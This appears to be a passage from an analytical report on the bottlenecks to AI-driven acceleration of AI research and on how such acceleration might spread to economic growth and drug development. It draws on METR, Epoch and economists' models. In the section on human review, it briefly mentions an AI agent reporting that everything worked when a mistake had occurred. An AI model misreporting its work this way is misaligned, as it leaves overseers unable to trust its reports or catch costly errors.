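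Random error doesn't explain the gap between the two estimates. Even with the larger of Whitfill and Wu's two margins of error, the first stays above 1 and the second stays below it. The data are a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. For the same company and year, You's estimate implies nine times as much for research as for training. A constant error in this ratio would leave σ unchanged, but a ratio that changed over the years could distort both estimates.

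The second version is especially vulnerable because research compute is always a third of training compute. That means the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, so the data can't show companies choosing more or fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu's one argument against the first version is that, if it were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer. They don't claim to know which version is correct.

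Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that the debate needs experiments. The most direct one would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the labour to save money, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be cheap but probably too imprecise. By the table's arithmetic, doubling the researchers increases progress by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and 47 per cent if it is 2.58, and few managers could tell those apart. Ten times the researchers would multiply progress by 1.8 or 4.6 respectively, so an experiment with a large change in labour would be far more informative.

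AI might also loosen this limit. If a company can predict how a change will work in its largest model from tests a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to extrapolate this way as fixed. If automated researchers were better at it than people, they could get more results from the same chips.

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is some evidence against the strictest version of the limit. Davidson (2026) says in *Updates from METR report* that it rules out strong views about bottlenecks that he has seen economists endorse, since more research labour has already produced a roughly twofold speed-up. He thinks compute could still become a bottleneck somewhat later, which he always found more plausible. His claim about the strong views needs a qualification, because the ceilings in the table apply when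 compute is fixed, and METR's published findings don't establish that Anthropic's compute for experiments stayed fixed.

### Training scale

A better algorithm may not help until it is used in a large training run. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that better pre-training algorithms had raised efficiency by a factor of about 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 a year in the largest ones. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of 3.4 for small models and nearly 16 for the largest. Cunningham and colleagues take this as conclusive evidence against the usual assumption that an algorithm helps equally at every size.

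They illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 200 adds nothing, because training compute is now the smaller number. If the company then doubles its training compute to 200, capability jumps to 40,000. In such a world, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could keep inventing better algorithms and see no benefit until somebody built more data centres.

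Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs. A company with plenty of chips has little reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, but university laboratories have few chips and do look for them. Cunningham and colleagues think an AI told to improve itself on fixed compute might look for such methods too. Nobody has tested this at a leading laboratory, and methods for small runs might be scarcer than methods for large ones.

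*METR Time Horizons* also argues that progress doesn't strictly depend on scale. Reinforcement learning made models much better in 2024 and 2025 while using a fraction of total training compute, so companies can sometimes find a new way to improve models without a much larger run. The post still predicted, as a best guess, that progress would slow in 2026 and 2027, though at Anthropic it has sped up so far. But companies kept enlarging their training runs throughout, so Davidson says METR's result leaves open how much progress depends on scale.

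### Data

Some of what researchers count as better algorithms may be better data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Companies have learned to filter out poor text before pre-training, and they spend heavily on expert answers and practice problems for post-training. If Millidge is right, an AI that invents training methods would speed up only a small part of the work of improving AI.

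Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between filtering text and making new practice problems. Filtering is probably a one-off gain, since a company can throw out the bad text only once. Companies can keep making new problems, and AI may be able to help design them. So far, OpenAI's agents fail to complete most tasks of this kind without help.

In an earlier study, Ho and colleagues found evidence against Millidge's argument: most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from each piece of data. If they are right, better algorithms would ease a data shortage. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data. If prices for expert-made problems rose while improvement slowed in the fields that rely on them, that would suggest data had become the limit.

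### The easiest optimisations

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples. They suggest that agents quickly find the easy improvements, like apples on the low branches, and then find very little more, however long they search. METR tested something close to this in July 2026 by having an agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible.

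The agent's first improvements were cheap, but its progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending on chips and on running the agent. METR estimated from interviews with human contributors that their labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and their returns fell much more slowly than the agent's. The agent was therefore better value than people on a small budget but not on a large one. The agent's results came from a single run on one task, and the human costs are rough estimates.

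This evidence counts mainly against the idea that a company can speed up research by running more copies of the same model for longer. It is weaker evidence about a better model, which might get further. Anthropic's repeated optimisation test supports that possibility, since newer Claude models did far better on it than older ones. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so the July plateau may already be out of date.

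Some parts of a training system also have limits on how much they can improve. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already use half of its capacity, nobody can make them more than twice as efficient. And if two necessary steps each use half the computation, making one of them ten times as efficient makes the whole process only 1.8 times as efficient, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little computation, such as in making a finished model run faster. It should help less with the basic design of models, where a proper test may need a large training run. Progress would then speed up until the parts that AI can't improve accounted for most of the computation.

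### Research judgement

Judgement about which ideas to test matters more when compute is scarce. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and 5 per cent of its ideas work. A researcher who could choose ideas that worked 10 per cent of the time would double the number of successes, as would doubling the laboratory's compute. AI with such judgement would therefore ease the shortage of compute. Without that judgement, adding many more agents would mostly produce more ideas that fail.

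Current models seem to lack it, judging by Anthropic's tests of their proposals and OpenAI's interviews about where its central ideas came from. Cunningham and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from a study by Si and colleagues, in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. But the reviewers were rating proposals, which can seem impressive and then fail as experiments.

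The strongest reason to expect this limit to fade is that models' judgement has been improving along with their other abilities. Judgement may improve more slowly than coding, because it may take months to find out whether a decision about the next model's design was right, and a laboratory makes few such decisions for a model to learn from.

Anthropic's code output gives a rough check on how strict these human limits are. Kwa considers a strict bottleneck, in which each piece of code needs a fixed amount of work other than coding. If that work took half of an engineer's time, faster coding could at most double the amount of useful code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code. So either other work took up no more than an eighth of their time, or they needed less of it per line than before, or much of the extra code wasn't useful. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusions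 about the size of the gain.

### Review and other losses

Human review of AI-written code is an easier limit to remove, though removing it carries some risk. If an engineer spent an hour a day checking colleagues' code in 2024, checking eight times as much at the same speed would take her whole working day. Companies have responded by letting AI do more of the checking, including the software company that He and colleagues studied. This avoids delays, but a mistake that reaches a large training run can waste weeks of computing, and it is hard to find if the agent has also reported that everything worked. A laboratory can therefore reduce the delay from human review if it is willing to accept more mistakes.

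Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, calls the combined effect of such problems "lossy self-improvement". AI does help to build its successors, but some of the benefit is lost at each step, and these losses compound. If 80 per cent of a gain survives each of four steps, such as choosing the idea, testing it, reviewing the code and moving to a full-sized model, only 41 per cent is left at the end.

A lossy loop can still accelerate. If the loop's strength would be 2 without losses, keeping 41 per cent reduces it to about 0.8, and progress fades unless staff and compute keep growing. If it would be 3, the same losses reduce it to about 1.2, and progress speeds up. Lambert's idea is therefore a good reason to expect less than the most dramatic forecasts, but ruling out an explosion would also require an estimate of the gains before losses.

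### Chips, money and politics

The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used to train notable models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. Both rates can continue only if the largest training runs keep taking a bigger share of the world's chips. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that share would grow tenfold in about seven and a half years, so one of the trends has to change eventually. Power supply could slow both.

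Funding is a more immediate constraint for a company that depends on investors. Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories pay for most of their work with outside investment instead of revenue, so a loss of investor confidence could slow research before any technical limit did. Todd describes the opposite possibility, in which better models bring in more revenue, which laboratories spend on more compute. This second feedback loop, through customers instead of algorithms, could offset some of the other limits for as long as sales kept growing.

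Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have dropped projects worth $85 billion over three years, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They don't estimate how much the cancellations slowed AI research, and companies may have built elsewhere.

Laboratories can also hold themselves back, and some paused part of their training for safety reasons in 2026. In September, Amodei called for all the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. A pause at one company does little to slow the others, and it ends when the company decides its safeguards are good enough.

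### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR looked for several of these limits inside Anthropic. Its November 2026 report, quoted by thezvi, said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR said it was "not confident" in this assessment because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

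Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version, so readers can't see what METR examined, how close any limit was, or what made it change its mind.

The finding is also limited because progress could continue for 12 months without continuing to accelerate. Anthropic expects to keep buying chips, so METR's conclusion doesn't show how far AI could improve itself on the chips the company already has. METR's list of limits also leaves out research judgement. METR itself inferred that the lack of visible bottlenecks creates a significant risk of even faster acceleration, though it might be missing important ones. Davidson made a similar distinction, saying the report greatly strengthened his belief that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately strengthened his belief that an intelligence explosion would follow.

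### Which limits have the best evidence?

1. **Research judgement.** Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's interviews with its staff and the outside trial by Kirgis and colleagues used different methods and found the same weakness. Each was small, and all of them describe models that newer ones may soon replace.
2. **Easy optimisations running out.** METR measured this directly by watching an agent's returns fall as it spent more, but on one task with one model.
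3. **Training scale.** The difference between small and large models is well supported for pre-training. Whether it would stop a laboratory with fixed compute is a guess, because no leading laboratory has had to work that way.
4. **Compute for experiments.** A σ below 1 would do more than anything else here to rule out an explosion, since it would cap research effort even with perfect AI researchers. But the only direct estimates fall on both sides of 1.
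5. **Human review.** It has slowed ordinary software companies, which then automated much of it.
6. **Data.** Researchers disagree about whether better algorithms need more of it or less, and the companies that know what it costs don't say.

Chips, money and politics don't fit into this ranking, because they depend on decisions that investors, voters and governments haven't yet made. They could slow AI research more than any of the six, and laboratory tests can't predict whether they will.

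## Would faster AI research transform the rest of expert work?

Even if the feedback loop overcomes those limits and AI research keeps speeding up for years, the work of lawyers and doctors would change only if the new models were also better at law and medicine. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a confident version of the argument that they would be. The writer it quotes accepts that robotics may take longer and that medicine and law may adopt AI slowly. But he argues that once models can automate AI research, "that's enough", because millions of automated researchers would solve the remaining problems.

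Faster AI research would transform other expert work only if skill at improving AI carries over to that work and a much faster AI industry speeds up the rest of the economy. Economists have modelled both steps and disagree mostly about the second.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide a model's abilities into narrow capability, which helps to improve AI algorithms, and broad capability, which produces economic value in general. Better algorithms may raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into the algorithms. For example, a model's skill at writing faster training code helps to train its successor, but its skill at drafting leases doesn't. Progress in algorithms could therefore sustain its own acceleration even if AI never got better at law.

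Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on the pass-through, which is the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If C₁ is narrow capability and C₂ is broad capability, the condition is

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C₁) × ε(C₁,A) + (d log ε(C₂,A) / d log A) > 1.

The first two terms measure how strongly efficiency speeds up its own improvement, directly and through narrow capability. The last term measures how the pass-through changes as efficiency rises, and it is negative if a smaller share of each successive gain carries over.

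Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then makes efficiency grow about 15 per cent faster (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). If the pass-through shrinks by 10 per cent with each doubling, growth in broad capability still speeds up slightly (1.15 × 0.9 ≈ 1.03). If it shrinks by 20 per cent, growth in broad capability slows down (1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92), even though efficiency growth keeps accelerating.

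The pass-through could shrink because some fields have less data for a model to learn from than others. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so ordinary scaling may be enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms. In other fields, a lack of data could keep AI from surpassing people. For example, most clauses in a lease are never tested in a dispute that would show whether they work.

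Other fields would still get some of the benefit of faster AI research if less of each gain carried over to them. If AI progress were twice as fast as before and only two thirds as much of each gain carried over to law, models would get better at law a third faster than before. The speed-up in law would disappear only if the amount carried over from each gain fell by half.

Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would plausibly include much of mathematics and programming, where answers are also easy to check. AI might then solve old mathematical problems and find new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields progressed slowly. This uneven progress could be dangerous before it was widely useful. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) warns that someone could use an AI that is superhuman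 only at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Learning from few examples

A discovery made in pursuit of a narrow goal could lead to progress in many fields at once. While trying to raise a benchmark score, an AI researcher might find a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. This would answer Patel's complaint that models don't improve on the job the way a new employee does. A law firm may have negotiated only 50 leases for a client, which is plenty to teach a junior lawyer but very little for today's training methods. Doctors and managers often have similarly few examples, so the same method could help them too.

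Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI agents will be better at making steady gains on benchmarks than at breakthroughs of this kind. But researchers can measure how quickly a system learns, as they do with ARC-AGI-3, so the search for better learning methods may suit AI agents better than most problems in law or medicine. It would be harder to check whether a model had learned the right lesson from a lawyer's corrections.

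### What unlimited free software would add

Even broadly capable AI might raise economic growth only slowly. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the standard version of this argument in a 2017 paper treating AI as a further stage of automation. When machines make some things very cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on the essential things that machines can't make, and growth comes to depend on those. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. According to the summary in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the 2017 paper also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

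Charles Jones calls tasks that hold back the others "weak links". He points out in the journal version of his essay, *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but has not made anyone 100 million times as productive. The US economy has still grown at roughly 2 per cent a year, as it has for 150 years.

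Jones and Tonetti estimate what would happen if AI did everything that software now does, at no cost and in unlimited amounts. If software's share of GDP is s, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, GDP is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP. With a σ of 0.5, the exponent is 1 and GDP rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 per cent. With the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, it rises by less than 1 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for larger parts of the economy.

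| Tasks done without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything except 5% of tasks | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The middle row assumes that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, earns half of all labour income. At a σ of 0.3, an unlimited supply of this work from AI raises GDP by only about a fifth. In the bottom row, where AI can do nearly everything, the GDP gain depends heavily on σ. At a σ of 1 or more, the gain has no limit in any row.

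These figures assume that nothing else changes, so the people and machines that used to do the automated work add nothing elsewhere. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as those already there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ). The gain from automating cognitive work at a σ of 0.3 would then be about 78 per cent instead of about 20 per cent. A programmer can't immediately do a nurse's job as well as a trained nurse, so the true figure would probably lie in between. For software the gain would still be only 3 per cent.

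The software example also counts only the tasks that software does today. Jones and Tonetti's historical study suggests that machines have contributed much more by taking over new tasks than by getting better at old ones. They calculate how much of US businesses' productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost if the businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. The loss is at least 87 per cent with a σ of 0.3, and 57 per cent with a σ of 0.1.

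Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they describe as "heroic". The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. But if the general finding is right, AI that became extremely good at improving AI and little else would add little to GDP, while AI that spread to new kinds of work could add a great deal.

### Growth as machines take over more tasks

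Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces more ideas, which improve machines and lead to further automation. They run the simulation at two speeds. In the slower version, which follows the record of US business as a whole, machines at first take over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to just 2.5 per cent by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant growth.

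In the faster version, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, starting at about 4 per cent of the remaining human tasks a year. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 per cent of tasks do, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slower version, whether some tasks always need people hardly matters for the next 75 years, because the economy remains far from automating everything.

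As with the feedback loop in AI research, growth in the simulation becomes explosive when its score exceeds 1. The slower version scores 0.95 and the faster one 2.06. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 in the slower version, without refitting the rest of the model, gives a score of about 1.3 under the simulation's rough formula. So the slower version is close to the threshold, though an economy just above it could still take many decades to speed up noticeably.

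Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reads Jones's essay as a strong case that the effects on growth will be modest in the medium term, even if AI keeps improving very rapidly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) instead forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The post puts Jones and Tonetti's fastest case at 13 per cent by that year, so they may have revised their preliminary figures.

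The assumed speed of automation matters a great deal. At a steady 4 per cent a year, automating half of the remaining human tasks would take 17 years, and at 1.7 per cent it would take about 41. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Even if firms took several years to adopt it, automation would be much faster than anything in the historical record on which Jones and Tonetti base their simulation.

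### Feedback through hardware and output

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gets a very different result by modelling several fields of research that help one another. Better software can help engineers design better chips, for example, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Higher output also pays for more research in every field.

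Like Burtsev's two laboratories, software and hardware research could therefore sustain an acceleration together even if neither could do so alone.

In their simulation, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research but only 5 per cent of work in other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity, where the model's output becomes infinite, within six years. They describe the simulation as simple, but it shows that a feedback loop below 1 in AI software wouldn't rule out explosive growth.

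Forethought estimates the chance that each of three loops could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself if people didn't deliberately slow it down. It gives software about 50 per cent, better chip technology about 65 per cent, and AI and robots building more chips about 80 per cent. The last would probably be the slowest to start, though, because chip factories take years to build.

Money could strengthen the loop sooner, through the customer revenue that Todd describes. Cunningham and colleagues add this effect to their condition. Counting only the compute used for training, it becomes

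strength of the algorithm loop + (response of output to capability × response of capability to training compute) > 1.

Output here can mean one company's revenue. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If capability rose by 15 points a year and caused all of that growth, each point raised revenue by about 7 per cent (ln 3 / 15 ≈ 0.073). The response of capability to compute is 6.5, so the money loop would add 0.073 × 6.5 ≈ 0.48. Added to the algorithm loop, which was about 0.56 in the calibration, that would make a total of 1.04.

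This rough sum does not come from their paper, and it probably overstates the effect, because some of the revenue came from customers just starting to use abilities that older models already had. Still, it suggests that the money loop could be nearly as strong as the algorithm loop. The money loop, unlike the algorithm loop, depends on broad capability, because customers outside software pay for AI only if it is good at their work.

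### Why the two results differ

Jones and Tonetti model a single process that automates the production of both goods and ideas, so AI research can't be automated long before everything else. Davidson and colleagues instead model software research as a separate sector that AI can automate first. They therefore start from the situation in question here, but they assume that the fourth link in the argument, AI doing AI research, already holds completely.

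Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief that weak links are a serious constraint. But the papers agree more about weak links than their headline results suggest. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti find that growth can explode once machines take over the last weak links. The speed of automation outside AI research therefore matters at least as much as how strongly tasks depend on one another.

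*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article for general readers by the four economists (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues), says that an intelligence explosion may greatly boost the wider economy if AI is deployed throughout it. Firms have been slow to adopt AI so far, which is a reason to doubt that the boost would come within a few years of the technology becoming available.

### Drug development

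AI researchers could speed up some parts of drug development enormously and others hardly at all. The illustrative times in the table add up to 12 years, which is fairly typical for a new drug.

| Stage | Years | What more intelligence could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target in the body and designing a molecule | 4 | Reading research, predicting structures, choosing what to make | Making molecules and testing them in cells |
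| Safety tests in animals | 1 | Planning and analysis | Watching for slow harm |
| Trials in people | 6 | Trial design, finding patients, paperwork | Waiting for the disease or side effects to develop |
| Regulatory review | 1 | Preparing and checking the application | Steps required by law |

If AI made the first stage ten times faster and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 12 years to 8.4. If that stage took no time at all, the total would still be 8 years. If AI made the first stage ten times faster and also cut a third from each of the other stages, the total would be a little under 6 years, so drugs would arrive in about half the time.

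More intelligence could help more by choosing better drugs to test than by speeding up trials. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials in people never reach the market, often because they don't work well enough against the disease. If two in ten succeeded instead of one, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new drugs, even if no trial finished sooner.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had already worked out. Evidence about which molecules help patients is much scarcer, and each new result requires a trial. An AI that learned well from few examples could make better use of that evidence, but it couldn't know the result of a trial that nobody had run.

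Money can shorten some waits in research, but biology sets a minimum length for others. Suppose a trial of a heart drug needs 600 heart attacks before researchers can compare the treated and untreated groups, and 2 per cent of participants have one each year. The trial takes two years with 15,000 participants, and paying for 30,000 cuts that to one. But a side effect that takes five years to develop won't appear in a one-year trial, however many people take part.

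Regulators sometimes accept an earlier sign that a drug works, such as lower blood pressure instead of fewer strokes. AI might find more such signs, but researchers would still have to show that each one reliably predicts what happens to patients, which can take years of follow-up.

The Covid vaccines show how much of the usual delay governments and companies can remove when they decide to. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. Nearly all of the time in between went on testing and manufacturing. Companies overlapped stages that they normally complete one after another, governments paid for production before they knew the results, and the virus was so common that trials quickly recorded enough infections. Scientists had also done much of the groundwork in earlier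 research on related viruses.

A fixed testing time delays the benefits of AI without limiting how large they eventually become. If researchers found ten times as many good drugs and governments and companies paid for ten times as many trials, patients could get ten times as many new drugs, starting about eight years later. If the number of trials stayed the same, most of the extra drugs would wait to be tested, and AI would help mainly by choosing which ones to test first.
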